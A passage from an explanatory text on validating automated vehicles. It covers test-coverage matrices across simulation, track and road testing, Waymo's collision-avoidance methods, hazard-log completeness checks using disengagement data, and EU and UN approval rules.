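| **Rain, pedestrian crossing** | 1 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| **Night, cut-in** | 5 | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| **Night, pedestrian crossing** | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| **Coverage at *n* = 10** | 37.5% | 15% | 52.5% | 100% |

Pooled coverage is now 100 per cent, but the vehicle has never encountered a real pedestrian crossing the road at night. If the simulated pedestrians are easier to see than real people in dark clothing, the vehicle could pass all ten tests and still hit someone on the street. At *n* = 1, a single simulated pedestrian would raise pooled coverage from 75 to 100 per cent.

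The developer should therefore report the whole matrix, although it is more cumbersome than a percentage. With three sources, the 180 cells in the HighD experiment would become 540. Not every source needs to fill every cell, because nobody should seek out near misses with real pedestrians just to complete a column. A sensible target would require real examples where engineers have not yet validated the simulator. In this case, the developer might accept the simulated cut-ins at night but insist on at least three track tests with pedestrians.

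### What each kind of testing can reach

Simulation is the cheapest way to test rare combinations of conditions. An engineer can put a pedestrian, heavy rain and a broken street lamp in one scene and run it a thousand times at different speeds. But the simulator contains only what someone modelled or a generator produced, and it only approximates real sensors and road surfaces.

Track tests expose a vehicle's actual tyres and sensors to physical conditions such as wet paving and reflections. The self-driving company Nuro uses a track in Las Vegas to recreate situations that are too rare or too dangerous for public roads, such as pedestrians stepping out from hidden places at night, erratic cyclists and traffic-signal outages. Its staff use static obstacles, moving platforms and moving road users. A developer could fill the empty cell in the matrix this way, although each test requires a crew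 and a time slot, and the track contains only what the crew brings to it.

Driving on public roads exposes the vehicle to events that nobody thought of and shows how often they occur, but it is a slow way to fill rare cells. In a comparison of test methods, the engineering consultancy HORIBA MIRA (2025) rates public roads as perfectly realistic but considers the mileage needed to cover edge cases impractical. The realism is also limited to the places and seasons in which the vehicle drove, so a shuttle tested from April to September has probably not encountered a street covered in wet leaves.

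According to guidance from the University of York, simulation can show that a system copes with known triggering conditions (circumstances, such as low sun, that can set off hazardous behaviour). It is less suited to providing evidence that the system can withstand unknown ones, so some tests with real vehicles will always be necessary.

### Assigning a condition to a test method

A workable rule is to use the cheapest method that reproduces whatever could make the vehicle fail. If engineers want to know whether the shuttle leaves enough room for a cyclist it has already detected, a simple simulation of positions and speeds is enough. To test whether it detects the cyclist against low sun, they need real sensor data or a sensor model checked against real data.

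For the shuttle, the rule might lead to these choices:

| Condition | Method | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Many combinations of cyclist speed, gap and parked vans | Simulation | The result depends mainly on planning |
| Child running out from behind a van | Track with a mannequin, then simulation at other speeds | Braking matters, and a real child would be in danger |
| Rain just below and just above 7.6 mm/h | Track with controlled sprinklers | The shuttle has to measure the rain correctly |
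| Low sun on wet paving | Road recordings, replayed in simulation | The glare depends on the actual street and is hard to model |

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in San Francisco and Phoenix, has to make such choices on a much larger scale. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company tests its software's response when another road user does something surprising, such as running a red light.

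Most often, Waymo's staff stage the conflict on a track and record an instrumented car's sensor data. They use mannequins where the risk to people is too high. Engineers can later change the positions or speeds of the other vehicles in the recording to make the conflict more urgent, so the test drivers never have to come dangerously close. Engineers can also add a recording of a hazardous situation from a road test to the collection if the sensor data may have made the situation difficult. They build a fully synthetic scene when staging a conflict would be too dangerous, such as at high speed, or impractical, such as when the track has no light rail.

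All these scenarios then run in simulation with the new software. The later SAE version, *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, 2026), describes the same arrangement. A scene can therefore come from a test track even though the new software ran only in simulation. The matrix should show both where the scene came from and where the software ran, with one column for replays of recorded scenes and another for fully synthetic ones. A replayed pedestrian comes with real sensor noise, but if the new software brakes earlier than the recorded car did, the simulator has to estimate what the sensors would have received from the car's new position.

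Waymo has also used simulation to predict what would have happened on the road if the human operator had not taken over, and *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) includes the collisions predicted this way. The situations are real, but the outcomes depend on the simulator, including its assumptions about how the other road user would have reacted.

### How Waymo chooses its scenarios

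*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) names three sources for the skills Waymo tests: analysis of what the ODD requires, research on human driving, and events its cars encountered on public roads. In the more detailed account of the process by Kusano and colleagues, engineers list combinations of road users, starting and ending positions, manoeuvres, traffic controls and road features. They remove combinations that the ODD excludes and those that cannot produce a conflict, such as two vehicles approaching from opposite directions and both turning right. They then consider factors that could make a conflict harder to handle, including hidden objects, steep slopes and low sun.

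The engineers don't test every remaining combination. If a car pulls out of a driveway into the path of a Waymo vehicle in the nearest lane, they expect much the same result whether the road has two lanes in that direction or five. They do vary whether parked vehicles block the view and whether the next lane is free. This keeps the number of tests manageable but relies on their judgement about which differences matter.

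To pass, the software must do at least as well as a reference model called NIEON, which represents an unimpaired human driver whose eyes are on the conflict. Waymo compares the numbers of collisions and serious-injury events, both within groups of similar conflicts and across all conflicts with vehicles or with pedestrians and cyclists. The grouping prevents good results in one type of conflict from hiding bad results in another. The benchmark is demanding. In reconstructions of fatal crashes, the model prevented 84 per cent of the serious-injury risk when it took the role of the driver responding to someone else's action.

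A comparison like this is uninformative if every scenario is so easy that both drivers pass, or so hard that both fail. Engineers therefore change the model's reaction time and use a z-test to see whether its failure rate changes by more than chance would explain. If it doesn't, they collect more scenarios for that group.

Suppose the model fails 20 per cent of the scenarios in a group and a slower version fails 40 per cent. With *m* scenarios, the test statistic is

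*z* = (0.4 − 0.2) / √(0.2 × 0.8 / *m*)

With 10 scenarios, *z* is about 1.6, below the usual threshold of 1.96, so the group cannot reliably distinguish the two drivers. With 50 scenarios and the same failure rates, *z* is about 3.5. A coverage count has no equivalent check, so a developer could fill a cell with ten scenarios that any driver would pass.

Waymo's method doesn't produce a crash rate, because the scenarios aren't weighted by how often they occur. The company uses other methods to discover unknown scenarios. Kusano and colleagues point to hazard analysis, tests of the vehicle platform and simulated deployments, which replay large amounts of ordinary driving.

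### Checking the simulator against real tests

Before each start of driverless operation, Waymo reproduces about 70 of the scenarios on a track, using the same software as the simulation. The targets are soft pedestrian and cyclist mannequins, and the car continues in automated mode even if it hits one. Waymo accepts the simulator if it produces at least as many collisions as the track tests and if, in most scenarios, the simulated car is level with or ahead of the real one at the same moment. A car that is further ahead has usually braked later or less, so the simulator should err towards predicting too many collisions.

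The comparison is direct, but the collision criterion uses only totals. If the real car hit the mannequin in three scenarios and the simulated car hit it in four others, the simulator would meet that criterion despite predicting the wrong outcome seven times out of 70. The position criterion gives some protection against this, though it applies only to a majority of the runs. Comparing outcomes scenario by scenario would be stricter.

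Using soft targets also limits what the tests can validate. High-speed conflicts between vehicles are too dangerous to stage, so Waymo simulates them synthetically, and engineers can't check those simulations against a collision on the track. The evidence for the simulator is therefore strongest for mannequins at moderate speeds.

Kusano and colleagues also ran the evaluation about ten times with the same software. The 95th percentile of the change in aggregate score was 1.5 per cent for collisions and 0.6 per cent for serious-injury events. Engineers can therefore attribute a larger change between two releases to the software. Low variation doesn't show that the scores are accurate, since a simulator can repeat the same error every time.

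Each sensor needs its own validation. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework* (2026) sets common requirements for virtual environments and further ones for reproducing disturbances to radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. These disturbances include radar signals that bounce off the road surface, lidar reflections from raindrops and overexposed camera images. If the shuttle's simulator darkened the sky and made the road slippery but produced no reflections from raindrops, its runs could fill the rain cell without testing how rain affects the lidar.

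A developer therefore has to validate a simulator for particular conditions. Good agreement between simulated and real results for pedestrians in daylight is weak evidence that the simulator is accurate for pedestrians at night. In the example at the start of this section, the ten simulated night crossings would be much more persuasive if the developer repeated three of them on a dark track and the car detected the mannequin at about the same distance as in simulation.

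### Estimating a crash rate in simulation

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025) built *TeraSim*, a traffic simulator that can estimate a crash rate. They calibrated its ordinary traffic with recordings of human driving, then added dangerous behaviours, which they call adversities. Each adversity has a trigger, a behaviour and a probability. For example, a driver who comes within 20 metres of a vehicle moving at least 5 m/s slower might fail to brake.

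If such mistakes occurred only as often as they do in real traffic, nearly all the simulated driving would be uneventful. TeraSim therefore uses a learned controller to make them more likely when they could endanger the vehicle under test. Sun and colleagues report that this makes estimating crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

The estimate then has to correct for the extra danger. In the standard method, each crash has the weight

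*w* = *p* / *q*

where *p* is the probability of the sequence of events in normal traffic and *q* is its probability in the altered simulation. If the simulator made a sequence 1,000 times more likely, a crash that follows it counts as one-thousandth of a crash. Any error in *p* carries over into the result, so the crash rate is only as good as the model of normal traffic.

Sun and colleagues tested the planning software of Autoware, an open-source driving system, in about 6,000 episodes that took 936 hours to run. They estimated that the planner crashes about once every 240 miles (4.16 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile). That is roughly 2,200 times their figure for an average human driver, which is about one crash every 540,000 miles (1.86 × 10⁻⁶ per mile).

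The planner received ground-truth perception from the simulator, which supplied the correct state of the traffic lights and surrounding objects, so the test could not reveal failures to recognise objects. If the simulation had included a delivery robot, the planner would have received its position as reliably as a car's. In a coverage matrix, these runs would count as tests of planning and leave the cells for perception empty. The crash rate also does not represent the whole Autoware system, whose own perception would make mistakes.

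In a separate demonstration with simulated sensors, another vehicle cut in sharply and the Autoware vehicle braked to a halt. When the road ahead cleared, it accelerated so cautiously that a vehicle behind ran into it. A developer who had tested cut-ins and following vehicles separately would have covered both categories but might never have seen this sequence. Sun and colleagues call it an unknown unsafe event, although it arose from a combination of behaviours that the simulator's designers had included.

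### Looking for missing scenarios

Developers can use accident records as an independent check on a list of scenario categories. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association compares its categories of traffic disturbance with data from the German In-Depth Accident Study and Japan's Institute for Traffic Accident Research and Data Analysis, and with a classification of pre-crash situations from the US road-safety agency NHTSA. An accident type that fits none of the categories would reveal a gap in the list. Version 4.0 of the association's framework, published in March 2026, extends the check to cyclists and pedestrians.

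Most crash records describe human drivers, and an automated vehicle may fail in situations that people handle easily, such as recognising a person in a carnival costume. They will also lack objects too new to have caused many accidents. Kusano and colleagues add that crash databases under-report some types of collision and contain little detail about the moments before a crash. Waymo therefore supplements these databases with video and sensor data from studies of everyday driving, including near-crashes.

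The Japanese framework limits its evaluation to events that are both reasonably foreseeable and preventable. It treats unforeseeable but preventable events as cases to collect and use to improve the system. The shuttle's first encounter with a delivery robot would be one of these cases. After that, the developer could no longer call such robots unforeseeable and would have to include them in the tests.

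Developers can increasingly fill gaps they find in test coverage by describing the missing scenes in words. *Scenario Coverage* (Bonny, Yildiz and Roy-Singh, 2026) shows a synthetic scene that Nuro generated this way. Nuro's job advertisement for a *Senior Staff Systems Engineer, Scenario Coverage Validation* describes a wider programme in which engineers divide a hierarchy of scenarios into parts, develop algorithms to evaluate coverage and design test scenarios, including synthetic reconstructions of accidents.

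Generating scenes from text makes an empty cell in the coverage table very easy to fill, which is a good reason to keep synthetic scenes in a separate column.

### When a change makes old evidence stale

Every test result belongs to a particular version of the software, set of sensors and ODD. When one of these changes, some of the evidence remains usable:

| Change | Usually still valid | Needs repeating |
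|---|---|---|
| New driving software | Scenarios and sensor recordings | Results that the change could affect |
| New or moved sensors | Descriptions of scenarios | Sensor recordings, simulator validation and results |
| New simulator version | Road and track results | Simulator validation and simulated results |
| Larger ODD | Results for unchanged conditions | Tests of new conditions and new combinations |

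Software changes affect road, test-track and simulation evidence to very different degrees. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association points out that a developer who relies on long-distance driving would have to repeat it whenever the system changed. Waymo needs to complete its collision avoidance evaluation within several weeks of choosing a candidate release, which is one reason it runs the tests in simulation. Its track recordings remain useful after a software change because the new software can process them.

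In the rain-and-night example, a major update would reduce the road column from 37.5 per cent to zero for the new version, while the simulation column could be full again within days. Old road results could still count if the update changed only something like the door chime, but the developer should have to explain why they still apply, for instance by replaying the recordings and showing that the vehicle behaves as before. Recording the software version in the matrix makes it possible to identify which results need this explanation.

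A larger ODD can require more new tests than the change in its description suggests. Waymo already had a driverless service in the suburbs east of Phoenix when it prepared to operate in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix. By its description, the new ODD was in some ways easier. Its maximum speed limit was 30 mph instead of 45, and it had no roundabouts or tunnels, so engineers could drop the scenarios specific to them. The main additions were light-rail crossings.

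The engineers could not learn from the written comparison what dense city traffic would be like, so they analysed recordings from cars that specialists had driven in the new areas. These areas had eight to nine times as many pedestrians as the suburbs. In San Francisco, groups of more than 20 people within a ten-second window were 50 times more likely. Scooter and skateboard riders passing within 3 metres at more than 5 m/s were 17 times more frequent in the two city areas.

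The engineers compared these findings with the scenarios carried over from the suburbs. Those included scooters travelling along the road or over a crossing, but didn't adequately cover riders who suddenly leave a crossing or travel against the traffic. The team added such cases, along with scenarios in which a pedestrian breaks away from a crowd. A coverage count based on "pedestrian" and "scooter" would have shown both categories as covered. Waymo found the gap by driving in the new area, and could then stage the missing cases safely on the track.

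### Coverage in EU and UN rules

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022; current consolidated version dated 24 March 2026) sets EU rules for approving fully automated vehicles. It requires manufacturers to define acceptance criteria for the remaining risk in the ODD. It gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative criterion, but allows other metrics if the manufacturer can show that they lead to an absence of unreasonable risk.

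*Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024) is voluntary guidance from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, and manufacturers may justify another approach. One appendix deals with scenario generation and coverage, and with how scenario tests fit with other safety work. Another addresses the credibility of virtual testing, with chapters on managing, verifying and validating the simulation tools. An addendum of the same title (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025) extended the guidance to testing for type approval and the ODD.

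The United Nations has gone further in making coverage an explicit part of approval, though its rules are not yet in force. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reported in June that the UN's vehicle standards forum had approved the first global regulations for automated driving systems. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) notified member states of the draft UN Regulation 185, which will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of the contracting parties object. A companion text, Global Technical Regulation 26, requires validation through virtual, track and real-world testing, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

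Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes Regulation 185, which requires manufacturers to explain how they chose scenarios to give reasonable coverage of the ODD and its boundaries, and to state the "methodology, metrics, and targets" they used. Assessors must check whether the combined coverage from all three pillars is enough to support the safety case. Manufacturers can measure coverage of both the scenarios they test and the driving skills the vehicle demonstrates. Using both measures would distinguish how many situations were tested from how many the vehicle handled successfully.

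Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, goes further in its commentary than the paragraphs it quotes. It tells developers that miles driven do not count as evidence, but none of the quoted paragraphs excludes mileage, and road testing is one of the pillars. It also calls reasonable coverage a pass/fail criterion. The assessor can reject a safety case for insufficient coverage, but the quoted text gives no minimum percentage. In a meeting record reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. Two manufacturers could therefore meet the requirement with different coverage formulas and targets.

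The details are still developing. GlobalAutoRegs lists a guidance document dated 13 November 2026 that covers test environments and the structure of the safety case, among other subjects. An October outlook for the next phase of the work lists evidence generation among the items needing further consideration.

It would help to settle how manufacturers should present combined coverage. The wording quoted by Foretellix would allow the pooled 100 per cent from the rain-and-night example. UN News reports that test environments, including virtual tools, must meet credibility criteria, so an assessor would have grounds to reject the ten night crossings if nobody had validated the simulator for darkness. To do that, the assessor has to know that all ten were simulated, which a matrix by source would show but the pooled figure would not.

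## Using disengagements to check whether the hazard list is complete

A hazard log, like a coverage matrix, contains only what its engineers thought of. Developers can look for gaps in the log by comparing it with the disengagements from their road tests.

### Identifying hazards before driving

Most methods for filling a hazard log combine a list of things with a list of ways they can go wrong. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), engineers apply guidewords such as "more", "less", "late", "early" and "none" to the functions of a design. For the city shuttle, one such function might be measuring the distance to the object ahead. "None" would mean that the shuttle has no distance reading, "late" that it brakes later than it should, and "more" that it overestimates the gap to a pedestrian.

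System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from the commands that pass between the parts of a system, including its people. Engineers ask when it would be dangerous to give a command, withhold it, or give it at the wrong time. The shuttle is dangerous if it fails to brake for a child, or if it brakes hard for no reason with a bus close behind. Neither case requires a broken component, so STPA suits the hazards that ISO 21448 covers.

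Engineers can use both methods on one vehicle. *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024), a study for the US Department of Transportation, describes an analysis of a generic Level 4 robotaxi. The analysts applied seven HAZOP guidewords to the vehicle's functions and six STPA guidewords to its control commands, and found 42 vehicle-level hazards, including driving mistakes, fire and problems in handing over control.

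Both methods start from the vehicle's design, so they are better at finding what it might do wrong than what it might encounter on the road. *Systematizing the Unusual* (Czarnecki, 2026) presents a method called GOBI that applies guidewords to the road instead. It begins with an ontology of everything that can be on or near a road, from manholes and trailers to festivals and wildfires. The engineer combines each element with guidewords for unusual conditions, such as "unsecured", "illegal" and "exploding", then discards combinations that make no sense or cannot occur in the ODD. Even a combination as odd as "exploding manhole" can describe a real hazard. New York's fire department had nearly 4,000 dispatches for manhole explosions between 2009 and 2018.

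Next, the engineer works out the causes and effects of each hazard and the right response to it. For example, smoke may rise from a manhole for minutes before an explosion, so a vehicle that recognises the smoke can keep its distance. The last two steps are to find public videos and photographs of the hazard and to annotate them. These often show other things going wrong, which the engineer adds to the ontology and the list of guidewords.

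The recordings contributed more hazards than the guidewords did. Czarnecki found about 100 hazardous conditions in the first pass, with help from GPT-4 and GPT-5, and the catalogue grew to at least 347 as the search for recordings went on. The systematic desk exercise therefore produced less than 30 per cent of the eventual list. The exact share depends on how finely the catalogue divides hazards, since it has many subclasses of foreign objects, but the gap is large enough to cast doubt on the completeness of any hazard log written only at a desk.

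GOBI also has gaps. Most of its recordings come from the United States and Canada, and most of the hazards involve human drivers. People upload striking events, so the catalogue doesn't show how often hazards occur. Applying "unusual" to "road user" might prompt the shuttle's developer to think of a delivery robot, but probably only if someone on the team had heard of one.

GOBI's entries describe conditions outside the vehicle, but the hazards in a log arise from the vehicle's behaviour. A useful log entry describes both, as in "the shuttle drives into a person it has classified as a fixed object". Engineers will later have to match real events to these entries, and "collision with pedestrian" would match too many events.

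According to Czarnecki, the main standards leave a gap that such a method could fill. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard, focuses on hazards that arise inside the vehicle, while ISO 21448 gives only a limited set of examples of external hazards and no systematic way to find others. UL 4600, an American standard for evaluating autonomous products, has long lists of hazards and guidance on whether a safety case is complete, but it mainly covers the system and the assurance process.

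### Tracing a disengagement to a hazard

Engineers first replay the sensor data and the software's internal messages from before the takeover to see what the vehicle detected, predicted and was about to do. They should also ask the driver. Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues (2026), in *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests*, analysed road tests of Autoware from recorded data alone. They acknowledge that this left out what the drivers had noticed or intended, and suggest short debriefs or notes made at the time.

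The engineers then decide whether harm was possible. Seegert and colleagues propose five levels of criticality, which also cover events where no collision was in prospect:

| Level | Likely result without the takeover |
|---|---|
| Critical safety failure | An accident or other serious danger |
| Precautionary (recoverable) | A brief misbehaviour, then recovery |
| Regulatory violation | A broken traffic rule, with no immediate danger |
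| Operational deadlock | A vehicle that has stopped safely and cannot continue |
| False positive | Safe and legal driving |

Simulation can help engineers choose the level, although the result depends on how the simulator makes other road users react, as with Waymo's predicted collisions. Engineers shouldn't drop an event just because it ends well in simulation. If the shuttle mistakes a delivery robot for a box and passes it without contact, the next robot might still turn into the shuttle's path. It is safer to ask whether the same failure could cause harm in a slightly different situation.

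Finding the cause means going further back than the first thing that looked wrong. In one of the Autoware tests, the planning software accelerated towards a bus because the perception software had lost track of it. Changing the planner would not have fixed the cause.

The last step is to search the version of the hazard log that was current before the drive. Ideally, one engineer describes the hazard without consulting the log and another looks for a match, because anyone who already knows the entries will be tempted to interpret one too broadly to make it fit.

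The search can have five outcomes, shown here with examples from the shuttle:

| Outcome | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Known hazard | A pedestrian steps out from behind a van, about as often as the log assumes | Check that the planned mitigation worked |
| Known hazard, more frequent than assumed | The same thing happens three times as often | Revise the risk estimate |
| Implementation fault | An update makes the shuttle exceed its specified speed | Fix the software and repeat the tests |
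| Missing hazard | The shuttle classifies a delivery robot as a box | Add the hazard to the log and review the ODD |
| Precautionary takeover | The driver brakes for a cyclist when the shuttle is already slowing down | Keep the record and look for a pattern |

An event can have more than one outcome. If a software bug makes the shuttle brake for no reason and the hazard log has no entry for needless braking, the developer needs to fix the bug and add the hazard to the log.

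The developer can recognise the second outcome only if they have recorded an expected frequency in the log. Suppose they expected pedestrians to step out dangerously close to the shuttle twice per 10,000 km, and it happens six times in the first 10,000 km. If the events are independent and the true average is two, six or more would occur by chance less than 2 per cent of the time, so the expected frequency is probably wrong. Four events would be much weaker evidence, since four or more would occur by chance about 14 per cent of the time.

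The safety performance indicators in UL 4600 serve this purpose. According to *Safety Performance Indicator (SPI) metrics (Metrics Episode 14)* (2020), they help check that the assumptions in a safety case are valid and that mitigations reduce risk as much as the developer expected. Selva Kumar (2024), in a thesis at Delft University of Technology, combines indicators based on UL 4600 with techniques for identifying hazardous scenarios. This makes sense because an indicator can track only a hazard that someone has already identified.

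Precautionary takeovers can reveal a hazard in how the driver and the system interact. Five of the six unnecessary takeovers in the Autoware tests happened as the vehicle approached an object it had detected, probably because the driver doubted that the vehicle had detected it. A sudden takeover can itself cause a crash. *Developing safety metrics for human-system interaction in heavy-duty automated vehicles* (Cosmin-Spanoche, 2024) argues that the guidance on metrics in UL 4600, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 doesn't fully account for safety drivers. The thesis models the tasks of the driver, the driving system and the fleet's operations centre, and derives metrics for alerts, transfers of control and trust.

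### Calculating hazard identification coverage

Once the engineers have sorted the disengagements, they can calculate what share of the hazards was already in the log:

Hazard identification coverage = |*D* ∩ *L*| / |*D*|

*D* is the set of distinct hazards that disengagements revealed during a stated period, and *L* is the set of hazards in the log when the period began.

No standard appears to define this formula. ISO 21448 has separate subclauses for identifying hazards, evaluating risk and setting acceptance criteria for the remaining risk, and Czarnecki's review of the three standards describes methods and lists of hazards but does not mention such a ratio. A developer who reports the figure should therefore state the counting rules with it.

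Suppose a log contains 80 hazards when a period of road testing begins. The disengagements reveal 12 distinct hazards, of which 9 were in the log, so coverage is 9 / 12, or 75 per cent. The other 71 entries may describe real dangers that didn't arise during the tests, but they don't affect coverage, so a developer cannot raise it by adding far-fetched hazards that never occur.

The formula counts each hazard once, however many disengagements it caused. If the 9 logged hazards caused 97 disengagements and the 3 missing ones caused one each, the log would account for 97 per cent of disengagements but only 75 per cent of hazards. The percentage of hazards is more useful for judging the log, because a hazard that has caused only one disengagement so far could still cause a death.

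Twelve hazards are a small sample. Even if they were a random selection from all hazards, a 95 per cent confidence interval for coverage would run from about 43 to 95 per cent, so a developer who reports 75 per cent one year and 83 per cent the next has probably not shown any improvement.

The result also depends on how broadly the engineers word each entry, much as ODD coverage depends on the choice of tags. An entry for "foreign object on the road" would match a ladder, a mattress and perhaps a delivery robot, while a log with separate entries for ladders and mattresses would have no match for the robot. Czarnecki describes the same tension between specialised categories and general ones with attributes. A practical rule is to accept a match only if the mitigation planned for the entry would have dealt with the event. If the planned mitigation is to stop for stationary debris, it would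 not be enough for a moving robot, so the robot would count as missing from the log.

After the calculation, the developer adds the three missing hazards to the log, which brings it to 83. Repeating the calculation with the same disengagements would give 100 per cent, but only because the engineers used those disengagements to find the missing hazards. To check the log again, the developer needs disengagements from new driving.

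### Estimating how many hazards remain

Ecologists use capture–recapture to estimate the size of an animal population. For example, they catch some fish in a lake, mark them and put them back. If a quarter of the fish in a later catch have marks, the first catch was probably about a quarter of the population.

Here, the log is the first catch and the disengagements are the second. If *n*₁ is the number of hazards in the log, *n*₂ the number that disengagements revealed and *m* the number in both, the share of the second catch that was already in the log should be close to the log's share of all *N* hazards:

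*m* / *n*₂ ≈ *n*₁ / *N*, so *N* ≈ *n*₁*n*₂ / *m*

With the numbers from the example, *N* is 80 × 12 / 9, or about 107. Together, the two sources contain 80 + 3 = 83 distinct hazards, which leaves about 24 unfound.

That number depends heavily on the matching. If the engineers rejected one of the 9 matches as too loose, the estimate would rise to 120 hazards, with 36 unfound. If they accepted one more match, it would fall to 96, with 14 unfound. A disagreement about whether a mattress is a foreign object could change the estimated number of unfound hazards by a third or more.

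Even with perfect matching, the estimate can be wrong because the formula assumes that the two sources are independent, and they seldom are. Engineers may choose test routes that exercise the hazards in the log, or they may have filled the log partly from earlier disengagements on the same streets. Either practice makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Precautions against logged hazards can reduce the overlap and make the estimate too high. For example, the shuttle's operator cancels the service when it snows because the developer has logged snow as a hazard, so snow never causes a disengagement.

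Unequal chances of discovery cause a further problem. Suppose that 200 hazards exist, of which 50 are common and 150 are rare:

| | Common | Rare | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hazards that exist** | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| **In the log** | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| **Revealed by disengagements** | 11 | 1 | 12 |
| **Expected in both** | 8.8 | 0.3 | About 9 |

The engineers thought of most of the common hazards and about a quarter of the rare ones, while the disengagements revealed almost only common ones. The two sources are independent within each group, but the totals are the same as in the original example. The formula would therefore again estimate 107 hazards, with 24 unfound, when there are really 200, with 117 unfound.

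Some hazards cannot appear in the second catch. A test driver won't take over for a danger that nobody notices, and some problems arise only when the vehicle has no driver, such as a passenger falling ill on an otherwise empty shuttle. The set of hazards also changes during the tests, because software updates remove some and introduce others.

The estimate of 107 is more likely too low than too high, because the hazards engineers think of first also tend to be common on the road. But the two lists alone cannot confirm this. A third source, such as crash records or a catalogue like Czarnecki's, would let the developer examine some of the dependence between sources. Without one, the estimate is a reason to keep looking for hazards, and it would be unwise to cite "24 remaining hazards" in a safety case. The estimate also doesn't measure how severe the hazards are. Koopman's alternative is to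 track how often surprises occur, which doesn't require counting all the hazards that exist.

### The Autoware field tests

Seegert and colleagues, from the Technical University of Munich, tested a Volkswagen van with an adapted version of Autoware on public roads in September 2025. They made 26 trips over four days on a suburban route of up to 9.9 km, which included city streets, rural roads and a stretch of highway. In 236 km of automated driving, they recorded 30 disengagements, or about one every 8 km:

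| Cause | Number | Share | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 12 | 40% | Lost track of a detected object (8), misread a traffic light (4) |
| Planning | 8 | 26.7% | Stuck behind vehicles parked in the lane (6), did not anticipate a vehicle hidden from view (2) |
| Human | 6 | 20% | Unnecessary takeover |
| Hardware | 3 | 10% | Failure of the interface between software and vehicle |
| Localisation | 1 | 3.3% | Position estimate drifted by about 2 metres |

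A component can perform well in a standard evaluation and still cause frequent trouble. The van, for example, passed 312 of 316 traffic lights (98.7 per cent) without a disengagement. In three of the other four cases, the software classified a red light as green or off. A hazard log would almost certainly include running a red light, but an engineer who saw only the success rate might underestimate how often the danger would arise.

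The 24 disengagements that remain after excluding unnecessary takeovers fall into only six types of failure. If each type counted as one hazard, a single missing entry would lower hazard identification coverage by 17 percentage points. The team did not compare the failures with a hazard log, so the study has no coverage figure. Some failures would clearly have counted as known, though. Autoware has a module for hidden pedestrians and another for intersections, but the team had switched both off because neither could handle the traffic on the route. The two disengagements for hidden vehicles therefore point to a missing mitigation more than a missing hazard.

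Driving the same route 26 times shows how often a failure recurs, but it is a poor way to find new failures. All six deadlocks behind parked vehicles occurred on the final segment of the route. Driving the same distance on 26 different routes would probably have revealed more distinct hazards, with less information about each.

The sorting depended on judgement, because an expert annotator assigned the cause and criticality level after the event. Seegert and colleagues acknowledge that the levels are subjective and suggest adding objective measures, such as the time left before a collision. Those measures would help with near misses but not with a van that has stopped safely behind a parked car.

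### California's disengagement reports

For about a decade, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) collected annual disengagement reports from companies testing automated vehicles in the state. Khan and colleagues analysed 8,216 reports from 2022 and 6,562 from 2023. The human driver initiated 86 per cent of the disengagements, sometimes as a precaution.

Each report had a field for the facts that caused the disengagement, but the 14,778 reports contained only 542 distinct descriptions. The repetition could mean that the same few problems kept recurring. It could equally reflect standard wording, since drivers wrote their descriptions from prompts the companies supplied, and the prompts changed between the two years.

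Khan and colleagues sorted the reports with known causes into seven categories:

| Category | Share |
|---|---|
| Predicting what other road users will do | 24% |
| Planning | 21% |
| Perception | 17% |
| System hardware, software and performance | 17% |
| Control | 11% |
| Localisation | 9% |
| Factors outside the driving system | 1% |

These shares depend heavily on which companies were testing. Apple submitted 73 per cent of all reports in 2022 and 49 per cent in 2023. Between those years, the share of Apple's reports attributed to prediction rose from 25 to 60 per cent, while the share attributed to planning fell from 32 to 8 per cent. A change in one company's software or wording could have produced much the same ranking, even if prediction is not the hardest part of driving for these systems.

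The categories also describe the part of the software that fell short, which is rarely enough to identify a hazard. "Inaccurate object detection" could involve a child, a plastic bag or a new type of vehicle. Khan and colleagues say that their categories generally describe insufficiencies, not root causes. Nobody outside the companies could therefore calculate hazard identification coverage from these reports, even with a hazard log.

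Khan and colleagues review a study of the 2021 reports that comes closer to separating gaps from faults. It attributed 69 per cent of disengagements to insufficiencies in specification or performance and 14 per cent to faults. The rest were unclear or out of scope. So most disengagements happened while the system was working as built. Developers may have expected some of these, for example if they already knew that a sensor performs poorly in fog.

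Khan and colleagues also tested whether language models could do the sorting. Given 80 examples from 2022, Google's Gemini Pro matched the human classification for 95 per cent of the 2023 reports, but for only 78 per cent of the distinct descriptions. The model did best on wording that companies often repeated. A developer looking for missing hazards cares most about the unusual descriptions, so a person should still read those.

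### Disengagement rates as a safety score

The public reports drew the most attention as a ranking of developers. Waymo (2019) announced that its rate in California had halved in 2018 to 0.09 disengagements per 1,000 miles, or one every 11,017 miles, and described the reports as a way for the state to understand how well a self-driving car was doing its job. But according to the law firm Fenwick, Waymo has also said that the metric "does not provide relevant insights" into its technology, and other developers have raised similar objections.

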